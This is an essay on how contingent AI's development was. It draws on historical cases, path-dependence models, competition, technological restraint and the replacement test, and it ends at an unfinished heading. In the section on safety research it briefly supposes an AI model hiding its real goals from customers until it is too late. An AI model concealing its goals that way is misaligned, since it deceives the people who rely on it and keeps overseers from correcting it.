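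An invention can also appear long after it becomes possible. People in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By then, Europeans had been using mechanical clocks for several decades.

The transformer seems to belong near the bottom of the table. Its inventors wanted a better translation system, and few people in 2017 could have guessed how much else it would do. But translation was valuable and many researchers were working on it, and they knew that networks that read one word at a time were slow. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation system that also processed the words of a sentence in parallel. It used mainly convolutions, a technique best known from image recognition. So at least one other team had reached the same goal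 with a different design. Even with a 30% chance of invention each year, the median wait for the transformer itself would have been almost two years, but people might have had something nearly as useful in the meantime.

Barnett and colleagues give an example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later. But OpenAI could do this only because the transformer had been public since 2017, so the example shows how fast a company can use newly available computing power once it has the right method. It is weak evidence about how long the method would have taken to appear.

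### When science splits in two

Wars have occasionally divided researchers into groups that could barely communicate, which provides a rough test of whether separate groups make the same discoveries. Clancy describes what Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found for World War I. Scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to enemy scientists fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less similar with every year of the war. Afterwards the gap stopped growing, but it didn't fully close. This suggests that discoveries aren't simply waiting for someone to make them, since the two sides would then have kept working on much the same things.

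American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation for much longer. After the Soviet Union opened up, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in the United States could solve it, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Whole subfields had grown up around Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold but remained small in America.

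Yet the arrival of this Soviet work had little visible effect on the total number of American papers or on how often other researchers cited them. Perhaps the most important ideas had crossed the border earlier, or perhaps both sides had found them independently. In either case, the two histories differed a great deal in their details, and people who looked only at aggregate trends would have missed the difference.

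### Societies that never met

The longest natural experiment ended in 1519, when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico. The ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. According to Barnett and colleagues, both societies still had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency, stone monuments, tax officials and professional armies.

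Some of the supposed convergence didn't happen. Barnett and colleagues cite the wheel as an invention that separate civilizations developed. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica made wheeled toys but not carts, wheelbarrows or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built a straight road more than sixty miles long. A lack of draft animals can't fully explain this, since people can push carts.

The dates also differed, with people in Mesopotamia writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica. This gap is compatible with the claim that most societies eventually invent writing, but it seriously weakens any attempt to use the same evidence to show that AI would have arrived in the same decade if other people had built it.

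Most importantly, a list of rough similarities can leave out the differences that determine what happens. The Spanish had ships that could cross an ocean and the Aztecs did not, so the Spanish reached Mexico and the Aztecs did not reach Spain. Two years later, Cortés and his local allies had destroyed the Aztec capital. Similarly, Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was less useful for a script with thousands of characters, and it changed China much less than it changed Europe.

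One reply to Drago's cases is that every invention arrives eventually, as the wheel did in Mexico. But Mexico got its carts from Spain, which is evidence that useful technologies spread, not that the Aztecs would have invented carts. Drago also objects that a theory with no time limit can't be tested, because any missing invention may just be late.

Another reply is that ancient or unusual societies aren't good evidence about modern technology. In *No True Scotland*, Maas considers several ways to decide which societies should count, and finds problems with all of them. If we define "real" civilizations as those with stone monuments, roads and armies, it is circular to say that they all developed these things. If we define them as those that left great works behind, we will favor people who built in stone over people like the Kushan. In the second century, the Kushan built wooden towers hundreds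 of feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

Maas takes more seriously the idea that only societies on the way to the industrial revolution should count. But historians disagree about whether the revolution depended on coal, population, printing, a culture of improvement or something else, so they would also disagree about which societies were on the way. He proposes including premodern cases by default, whether they show convergence or divergence, and then arguing about how much weight each deserves.

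That rule seems right, but it doesn't settle how relevant the Aztec cart is to AI. A society with a few thousand craftsmen can easily miss a good idea for centuries. AI has far more researchers and enormous rewards for success, so in this respect modern technology should be much more repeatable. However, AI researchers read the same papers, use the same software and move between the same companies. Unlike the Aztecs and the Spanish, frontier developers are not independent of each other, so if five laboratories settle on one design, four of them may have copied the fifth.

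*Water Above the Ocean*, whose author generally agrees that technology shapes society, answers Mechanize with a comparison from politics. Britain was probably going to lose its colonies eventually. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

### How early luck can decide the outcome

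In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly argued for the same view before Mechanize did, but admitted that indisputable proof would require a time machine. Without one, we can at least study simpler systems that are easy to rerun.

The *Pólya urn* starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. Red balls might stand for users of one technology and blue balls for users of another, with each newcomer copying a randomly chosen earlier user.

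The chance of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders with exactly two reds, red-blue-red and blue-red-red, each have a chance of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The chance of exactly two reds in three draws is therefore 3/12, or 1/4. The chances of no reds, one red and three reds are also 1/4 each. In general, after n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n+1).

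In any one run, the share of red balls settles down because each new ball changes it less than the one before. But it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If we tossed a fair coin instead, the share of heads would settle near 50% in every run. We couldn't tell from a chart of one long run which process produced it, since both lines become flat.

On average, the share of red balls stays the same, so nothing corrects early luck. The next table shows how much a single draw matters at different stages when half the balls are red.

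| Balls in the urn | Difference that the next draw makes to the expected final share of red | Typical spread of the final share from here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33 points | 29 points |
| 10 | 9 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.5 points |

So whether small differences matter depends on when they happen. Someone who studied the urn only after the ten-thousandth draw would find it very stable and might wrongly conclude that it could never have turned out differently.

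The economist Brian Arthur built a more realistic model, in which people choose what is best for them instead of just copying others. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, because users gain experience and manufacturers improve the product.

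Suppose a buyer's natural preference between technologies A and B is worth 10 units, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. At first all buyers follow their own preference, so each adoption moves A's lead over B up or down by one at random. If A gets 11 adoptions ahead, every buyer from then on chooses A, including those who naturally prefer B. The same is true for B if it gets 11 ahead. On average, one of them wins after 11², or 121, adoptions.

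Before the first buyer arrives, each technology has a 50% chance of winning. If the first buyer chooses A, A's chance rises to 12/22, or 54.5%. If the first buyer chooses B, A's chance falls to 45.5%. One person arriving a few minutes earlier or later therefore changes A's chance of winning by 9 percentage points.

The winner needn't be the better technology. B might have improved faster than A if people had used it, but once A has won, nobody has a reason to try B. A small subsidy for B won't help, because a subsidy would have to make up for A's whole lead. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can make this lock-in worse.

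The result reverses if popularity makes a technology *less* attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as people use up the best sites for dams. Whenever one technology gets too far ahead, new buyers choose the other, so the shares return to the same balance in every run, like the ball in the bowl.

Arthur uses "small event" to mean anything the observer doesn't know about, such as the exact times at which buyers arrive. He adds that someone with complete knowledge could predict the result. The 50% in his model is therefore a credence, and the quantum chance could be quite different. If the first hundred buyers would arrive in the same order in nearly every branch, the same technology would win in nearly all of them, even though no economist could have predicted which.

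### Eight parallel music charts

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same market several times with real participants. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided into eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

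The researchers used the group without download counts to measure quality, because its members chose independently. They measured unpredictability as the average difference between two worlds in a song's share of all downloads.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. Popular songs were more popular in all eight worlds than among independent listeners, and songs' popularity varied more between worlds than between randomly chosen groups of independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded, which made popularity harder to ignore.

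Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any result. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, the researchers swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

Quality should count for more in AI than it did in the song experiment, because engineers can test whether one neural network beats another and there is no such test for songs. But an early leader in technology also has an advantage that no song in the experiment had, because a technology improves with use, while the songs stayed the same however many people downloaded them.

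The best-known example of such an advantage is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David wrote in 1985 that typewriter makers chose the layout in the 1870s partly to stop the metal arms from jamming. Typists then learned it because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it, so it survived long after jamming had ceased to be a problem, as *Perspectives on Path Dependence* also recounts. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that nobody had shown QWERTY to be worse. The most favorable tests of its main rival, the Dvorak layout, came from the US Navy, and August Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in them. A later government test found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that the evidence of a large loss is weak. But their objection is to the claim that the market chose badly, and it leaves open whether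 a different, equally good layout could have won.

### Graphics chips and neural networks

AI research has also had approaches that took an early lead. Computer scientists call it a *hardware lottery* when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

For decades, the available hardware and software held neural networks back. Researchers worked out backpropagation, the standard method for training them, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. In 1989 a team combined it with convolutional networks, which later became the leading method for recognizing images. These advances had little effect at the time because training a neural network mostly consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and ordinary processors did too few of these operations at once. Most AI researchers wrote explicit rules in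 programming languages such as LISP, which suited rules very well but hardly suited neural networks at all.

This changed with graphics chips, which were developed for video games and perform many simple operations in parallel to draw images quickly. In the 2000s, researchers began to use them for neural networks. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

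The chips that made modern AI possible were developed largely to meet demand for video game graphics. That demand came from many millions of customers, so no small difference would have removed it. Scientists and engineers also had uses for parallel chips. If Nvidia had failed in the 1990s, a competitor would probably have sold chips that could train neural networks, though perhaps a few years later or with worse software.

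The chips then affected which neural networks did well. Because an LSTM processes one word at a time, it leaves much of a graphics chip idle during training, while a transformer uses much more of the chip. If very fast sequential processors had been available, the transformer might have had much less of an advantage.

This is contingency if we compare histories that separate in 1980, before anyone knew what kind of chip would become cheap. But if they separate in 2016, every laboratory already has the same graphics chips and the same reason to look for a design that uses them fully. The earlier luck then makes the later discovery more likely, just as the urn becomes predictable once it is full of balls.

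Since 2017 the transformer's advantage has probably grown for reasons that have little to do with the original idea. Chip designers optimize for the operations that transformers use, programmers write software for them, and thousands of researchers know how to tune them. Designs that need other operations are at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, an alternative method for recognizing images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips, so it is expensive to find out whether they are any good.

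However, the transformer itself displaced an established design, which is strong evidence against permanent lock-in. In 2017 LSTMs had the software, the experts and the commercial products, including Google's translation service. Within a few years, language researchers had largely abandoned them. In Arthur's model, this happens when the newcomer's advantage is greater than everything the leader has gained from its popularity. A design ten times as efficient as the transformer would probably displace it today, but one only 20% better might not, because companies would have to give up a much larger investment in chips and software than they did in 2017.

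### What was probably bound to come

The safest prediction is that, if history were rerun, people would again build large models that learn from data once computing power became cheap enough. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, gwern argues that neural networks could not plausibly have succeeded in the 1970s. Even if someone had invented backpropagation in the 1950s, or convolutional networks twenty years early, there would have been no computers powerful enough to get impressive results. Researchers had plenty of good ideas but could not tell them from the bad ones. Residual connections, for instance, which help train very deep networks, appeared in the 1980s to no effect and became important only after others reinvented them in 2015.

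The earliest possible date for the AI boom is much firmer than the latest one. According to gwern, someone who already knew the right techniques could have produced impressive results on supercomputers years before the boom. But finding those techniques took many failed experiments, and nobody would pay to run them on a supercomputer because neural networks had such a poor record. Progress had to wait until a researcher with almost no funding could run the experiments on a single graphics chip. Thousands of people could then try, and it no longer mattered much which of them did.

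The argument seems right for learned models in general, and it fits Clancy's picture of a robust trunk, but it is weaker for the architecture. The transformer had a very large advantage over the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, but they couldn't compare it with designs that nobody has invented, or that nobody has spent billions of dollars improving. A rerun of history might well produce a different architecture with similar abilities. This would matter little to most users. It could matter more for safety, because some designs may be easier to inspect than others. For example, a model that reasons in written words leaves a record that people can read, unlike one that reasons entirely in internal numbers.

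AI advances could also have come in a different order. In the mid-2010s, some of the most celebrated AI systems learned to play games by trial and error, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Language models that could hold a useful conversation came several years later. Both lines of research depended on neural networks and fast chips, but not on each other, so they resemble the two separate chains of inventions that can appear in many different orders. Reasoning models later combined the two lines of research.

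If the language models of 2018 to 2020 had performed worse than their developers hoped, more money might have gone to agents trained in simulated worlds, and those agents might have learned language later. They would have started with goals and strategies from their simulations, while today's models started with an enormous amount of human writing. Both routes could lead to equally capable systems by the same year, but those systems might behave very differently.

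## Do competition and profit force the same choices on everyone?

Different inventors might have produced different kinds of AI, but they would still have faced rivals and customers. If one kind earned more money or helped win more wars, it could have spread from wherever it first appeared, and people who preferred another kind might have had to switch.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described this mechanism in 2015 and called it *military–economic adaptationism*. Groups try different ways of living and working. Those that gain more wealth or military power as a result grow or are copied, and the rest have to adapt or lose ground. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Dafoe said that competition "forces us through" the doors that technology opens. He was replying to critics of technological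 determinism, the view that technology drives history, who sometimes say that people decide whether to go through those doors.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. After taking power in the early 1600s, the Tokugawa regime gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. For more than 200 years, Japan had few firearms and little contact with the outside world. Historians dispute how few, since some hunters and farmers kept using them. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags so they could ask him to stop firing, and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years, a revolution brought in a government that set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone, and probably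 lasted that long only because Japan is an island.

Few cases are this clear, because people usually adapt before anyone forces them to. Engineers can find out which wings fail by testing them in a wind tunnel rather than crashing a plane, and a company may similarly drop a product because it expects to lose money on it. Competition can therefore affect decisions even in years without wars or bankruptcies, but it does so through expectations, which can be wrong.

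### How quickly does competition work?

Suppose some groups adopt a technology, others refuse it, and no group switches. The adopters start with 1% of all resources, and their resources grow faster than the refusers' by a fixed percentage each year.

| Adopters' yearly advantage | Time until they have half of all resources | Extra delay if they start with 0.5% instead of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 232 years | 35 years |
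| 10% | 48 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 7 years | 1 year |

In every row, the adopters end up with nearly everything, whatever share they start with, so full adoption is an attractor. A small difference at the start only changes when they get there. But with a 2% advantage, the process takes so long that something else will probably interrupt it. Copying would speed it up, and isolation like Japan's would stop it.

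A less efficient arrangement can also survive for decades if people like it and the cost is bearable. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about Britain's early electricity system, a collection of many small local networks. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that this suited British ideas about local democracy. Britain kept the system until the extra cost grew too high, then built a national grid.

Military competition may constrain countries' choices less today than it did for most of history. Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbors, so fear of invasion probably doesn't determine its housing policy. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined, but points out that politicians still respond strongly to the claim that their country is falling behind an adversary, which is very common in debates about AI.

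### Large patterns and single decisions

Dafoe noticed that researchers who study technology up close, through interviews and records of meetings, usually conclude that people's choices determined what happened. Researchers who study whole centuries are more likely to be determinists. He thinks each group can be right about the scale it studies.

He compares them to scientists who study water. Some have found that wind causes waves, and others that thrown stones do. Another scientist notices that the sea rises and falls with the position of the Moon. The others would be wrong to dismiss this because they can't see the Moon pulling on any single wave. But the tide doesn't explain the waves, which can drown a swimmer even at low tide.

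The same event can look very different at the two scales. Dafoe mentions that the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their prewar paths within a decade of World War II. The war's economic effects were damped, but it killed tens of millions of people and left Germany divided for four decades. A chart of GDP would show that the war made little lasting difference to output but leave out most of its consequences.

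### What the mechanism needs

The table above shows why the advantage has to be large and quick. It also has to be an advantage over the best alternative. If a technology is worth $10 billion a year and a substitute is worth $9 billion, a country that uses the substitute instead loses only $1 billion a year.

The number of rivals matters because it takes only one of them to build something. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of holding back, there is a 59% chance that all of them do. With 35 companies the chance is 2.5%.

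Finally, an agreement to hold back can remove the pressure, but only if someone can enforce it. If a company would gain $10 billion by cheating and inspectors catch half of all cheaters, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter it. So competition should force the same choice on everyone when the advantage is large and quick, there is no close substitute, there are many rivals, and nobody can enforce an agreement.

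### Four attempts at restraint

Barnett and colleagues, who think the future of AI is already largely fixed, accept most of these conditions. They write that people fail to prevent a technology when it offers "quick, overwhelming" advantages, and discuss four cases that seem to test this claim.

They regard nuclear weapons as the real test, because no conventional weapon comes close to matching them. Many countries built and kept nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop their spread. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance and law, reads this history differently. He writes in his Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have such weapons today, so about three-quarters of the programs left no lasting arsenal.

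Both readings are correct. If each of 35 countries had an independent 75% chance of stopping, the chance of all 35 stopping would be about 1 in 24,000. Restraint by most countries therefore did almost nothing to keep nuclear weapons from existing, but it greatly reduced the number of governments that could start a nuclear war. Some of the countries that stopped could rely on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally instead.

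**Encryption.** In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, restricted its export and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a backdoor for the authorities. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. This is their best example, since copying software costs nothing and nobody could enforce the rules. But the policy had lasting effects. To comply with the export rules, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

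American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012. Public fear, strict rules and rising costs all contributed. Barnett and colleagues argue that the country could do without new reactors because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power worked about as well. Drago uses energy to argue the other side. Solar and wind power couldn't compete at first, but governments subsidized them until they could. On this view, earlier political choices help determine which option is cheapest, and so which one competition selects.

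Dafoe is more doubtful and thinks people often overstate how easily a technology could have taken another path. For example, Maas's essay reports that electric cars had the same share of the American market as gasoline cars in the 1900s, then lost because buyers thought gasoline cars more masculine. That may have played a part, but batteries were also heavy and expensive. In the interview, Wiblin suggests the moderate position that a determined effort might have brought in electric cars five or ten years sooner.

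**Human cloning.** Scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in 1997. Nearly thirty years later, nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues call this a genuine counterexample but add that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Drago objects that such explanations make the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology wasn't decisive. This is a fair objection to explanations invented afterwards. But people could have predicted in 1997 that a clone would take about twenty years to grow up, so we can conclude that cloning offered no quick advantage without relying on what people later did. For AI, too, we should estimate the advantage before looking at the history.

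### A catalogue of abandoned technologies

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, with a rough rating of how relevant each is to advanced AI. The essay describes some of them:

| Technology | What happened | For how long | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanized sawmills | English investors avoided them | Centuries | They wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them |
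| Bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima | Edward Teller proposed it, but nobody built it | Since the 1950s | Probably that existing bombs could already destroy any city |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Governments ended development | Since the 1960s | Risk and cost |
| Weather control in war | The US ended the program it had used in Vietnam | Since the 1970s | Treaties |
| OGAS, a Soviet computer network | A committee canceled it | About 20 years, until the internet arrived | Probably rivalry between ministries |
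| "Machines that think" | DARPA, the US military research agency, ended a ten-year program | About 20 years, until deep learning took off | DARPA preferred practical uses of computers |

Maas argues that we underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were never built get much less attention than those that were. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

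That is probably true, but a list of abandoned technologies has the same weakness as Merton's list of double discoveries. It doesn't show how many technologies people could have restrained and didn't. Most of the military examples also had a good substitute. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. But all three already had nuclear bombs.

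The catalogue is therefore good evidence that people don't build everything they can, but much weaker evidence that they would give up something with an overwhelming advantage. It also shows that chance can matter more when the advantage is small. For example, a false rumor about the law was enough to stop the English sawmill.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

The advantage is probably large. Companies certainly act as if it is, spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers each year, but that spending reflects what they expect to earn, and they may be wrong. The advantage also seems to come quickly. Maas notes that restraint is easier when a technology needs a long and uncertain effort with nothing to sell along the way. AI did not fit this description in 2022, and the mismatch is even clearer now, since companies can sell each model while they develop the next.

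Whether AI has a substitute depends on what it would replace. Barnett and colleagues point out that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Drago replies that people will pay a lot for tools that keep them employed, and that these tools could stay competitive for a long time wherever AI alone still performs poorly. They may do so for years, but it gets harder as AI's weaknesses disappear.

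Companies and governments have more freedom when they choose between systems that perform similarly. Suppose a model that reasons in readable words performs almost as well as one that reasons in internal numbers. A company could choose the readable model, or a government could require it, with little loss. If the unreadable model were twice as good, the pressure to adopt it would be severe. Competition could therefore make capable AI nearly certain without determining many of its features. Countries also have a choice about whether to build their own models, because they can usually buy access to someone else's if the owner is willing to sell.

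Few companies are serious rivals at the frontier of AI, which makes restraint easier than it would be among 35 companies. But while chips are scarce, a company that cuts back frees chips for its competitors, so its restraint may affect who builds a system more than whether it gets built. That is a problem for any company that limits its own pace, as some AI companies proposed to do in 2026.

The biggest difference between AI and encryption is in enforcement. A finished model is software, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. But training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, nearly all of which depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. Governments could in principle count these chips and inspect the data centers, much as they monitor nuclear material.

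Algorithmic progress would weaken such controls over time. Suppose a treaty limited training runs to a hundredth of the compute that some capability requires. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, developers could reach the capability within the limit after about 4.2 years, or later if the limit also slowed research. Unless governments kept lowering the limit, the treaty would delay the capability without preventing it.

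### When is a delay enough?

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that they can give up a transformative technology entirely. This concession is important because a long enough delay can matter as much as prevention. The Tokugawa restrictions on guns lasted for more than seven generations, so their eventual end made no difference to nearly everyone who lived under them.

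A delay of a year or two can matter if it changes the order of events. In the earlier example of a safeguard due half a year before a dangerous capability, the capability came first in about 24% of reruns. If a treaty delays the capability by a year without delaying the safeguard, that share falls to about 2%. But researchers may need the delayed models to develop the safeguard, so it could be delayed too. If it is delayed by nine months, the capability still comes first in about 14% of reruns. If both are delayed by a full year, the share stays at about 24%.

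Competition supplies some safety, since few customers want a model that ignores their instructions. One way to make models follow instructions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers who worried about advanced AI helped develop this method. Dafoe suggested to 80,000 Hours that without them, companies might still have developed it perhaps two years later, because they would have needed it for their products.

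Some of the effect of safety research would therefore disappear in the long run, just as the effect of losing an inventor might. Dafoe concludes that safety researchers should focus on problems that the market won't solve in time. For example, a model might hide its real goals so well that its customers have nothing to complain about until it is too late.

### Can belief in inevitability make it come true?

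Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses this example of a self-fulfilling prophecy to argue that expectations about AI will affect what happens. Companies that believe powerful AI is coming may rush to build it first, and so bring it about.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at many different tasks. They think confidence in its arrival depends on assumptions about history that nobody can prove, such as that technological progress will remain exponential. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated such a trend and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because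 enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Belief in inevitability could also discourage governments from acting. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. A senator and Nvidia's chief scientist both compared AI to a genie that nobody could put back in its bottle. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned that some experts wanted a pause in AI development, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that the assumption of inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out a pause.

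The hearings are weak evidence for that conclusion, because Blumenthal may simply have predicted correctly what Congress and the companies would do. Leach also finds it contradictory that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but warned that strict regulation would hold it back. Both claims can be true if AI will advance somewhere in the world regardless and strict regulation could make the United States lose its lead.

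The obvious reply is that competitive pressure exists whatever people believe. Perry's ships would have been just as powerful whatever people in Japan believed about technological determinism. Dafoe adds that people who want to change history need to know accurately what they can change, or they will waste their effort where competition cancels it out.

A simple game shows when each side is right. Two developers each choose whether to build a risky system now or wait until it is safer. Each gets 3 points if both wait and 1 if both build. A developer that waits while the other builds gets 0. Which side is right depends on how much a developer gets if it builds while the other waits.

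If a developer gets 4 for building while the other waits, building is always better, whatever it believes about the other. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other waits, and 1 rather than 0 if the other builds. But if it gets only 2 for building alone, perhaps because it fears losing control of the system, the better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to build. If it puts that probability at p, waiting is worth 3(1−p) on average and building is worth 2(1−p) + p, so waiting is better whenever p is below one half. Two such developers will both build if each is sure the other will, but the same two would both wait if they trusted each other to wait.

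Fisher and Severini's argument does not depend entirely on the second version, because the points reflect beliefs. Nobody races to build something they consider worthless. Experience can correct these beliefs, since a company whose AI earns nothing will eventually run out of money, but this may take years. A mistake about a rival can also have permanent effects before anyone discovers it. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never came close, but by the time this was clear, the American project was well on its way to a working bomb.

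Predictions can also be self-defeating. Jedlička argues that many accounts of AI's future leave out resistance from people who expect to be harmed, and that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before such AI exists. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses an early sign of resistance, a lecture that US senator Bernie Sanders published in October 2025 under the title "AI could wipe out the working class". If enough voters come to believe that AI will replace them, that belief could lead to laws that slow AI down.

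Nobody knows which version of the game better describes AI. One test would be whether each leading developer would stop if it could verify that all the others had stopped. A developer that would stop is playing the second version, and reliable inspections could change its choice. One that would instead use the chance to get ahead is playing the first, and only a penalty or a smaller prize would change its choice.

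## How far can decisions by a few people or firms change the path?

If Alexander Graham Bell had died in 1875, people would still have had telephones, because Elisha Gray had a nearly identical design. Bell's effect on history is therefore the difference between what he did and what Gray would have done instead, not the whole value of the telephone. Bell may have made a large difference to who owned the American telephone industry, but he probably made very little difference to when the telephone arrived.

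The *replacement test* applies this reasoning to any person or firm by comparing what they did with what the next actor in line would have done, and when. Even a brilliant inventor makes little difference if an equally good rival was a month behind, but an ordinary officer can make an enormous difference if no one else is on duty.

### What happens if the leading company stops?

Suppose the leading AI developer is six months ahead of its closest rival and stops for good. If the rival works independently, it matches the leader's last model after six months, and from then on the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. But the rival may speed up, slow down or stop.

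| What happens after the leader stops | Time until somebody matches its last model | Delay to the frontier after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival continues at the same speed | 6 months | 6 months |
| The rival speeds up by 25%, using the leader's chips and staff | 4.8 months | None |
| The rival slows to half speed, because it had been copying the leader | 12 months | 18 months |
| The rival also stops, and a third company, a year behind the leader, continues | 12 months | 12 months |

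The speeds are invented, but both effects exist in AI. While chips are scarce, rivals can rent any that the leader gives up. They also learn from the leader, even if they learn only that a method works, as Anthropic could from OpenAI's reasoning models. The delay to the frontier is therefore limited to about six months only if the rival needs nothing from the leader and doesn't follow its example.

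### Leaders and scientists who died

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth. They studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, while a bad economy often causes ordinary changes of government. For the 57 deaths since World War II with enough data, they compared the country's growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after.

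Jones and Olken tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction, after a leader died, and found that it did. They couldn't simply average the changes because some of the dead leaders had been good for growth and others terrible, so the improvements and declines would have offset each other. Replacing a leader with one who was one standard deviation better raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which over five years makes an economy almost 8% larger than it would otherwise have been.

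Jones and Olken found a strong effect in autocracies, especially where little limited the leader's power, but no clear effect in democracies. This fits the replacement test, because parties, courts and legislatures restrict a democratic leader and the successor in similar ways. But the sample is small, and an autocrat's death can start a power struggle that may affect growth whoever wins. William Easterly and Steven Pennings later tried to estimate individual leaders' contributions to growth, and could distinguish only a small share of them from luck.

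A later study by Jones and Olken, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), is closer to a rerun of history with one small difference. They compared the 59 successes with the failures among 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Whether an attempt succeeds can depend on something as small as a turn of the head. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt on one failed.

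Science seems to recover better from the loss of a leading figure, though not by returning to the same path. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist's death, their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover.

Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin then studied how whole fields changed after the deaths of 452 star scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Collaborators published less in the dead scientist's field, but researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8.6% more. Within about five years, these researchers had made up for the collaborators' decline. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

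A chart of papers per year would therefore show damping, even though the ideas in those papers had changed. The star may have been holding some of the new ideas back, since outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a field's living leader. If AI is similar, removing a dominant laboratory might greatly change the direction of progress while having little effect on the total.

### Two officers with nobody to correct them

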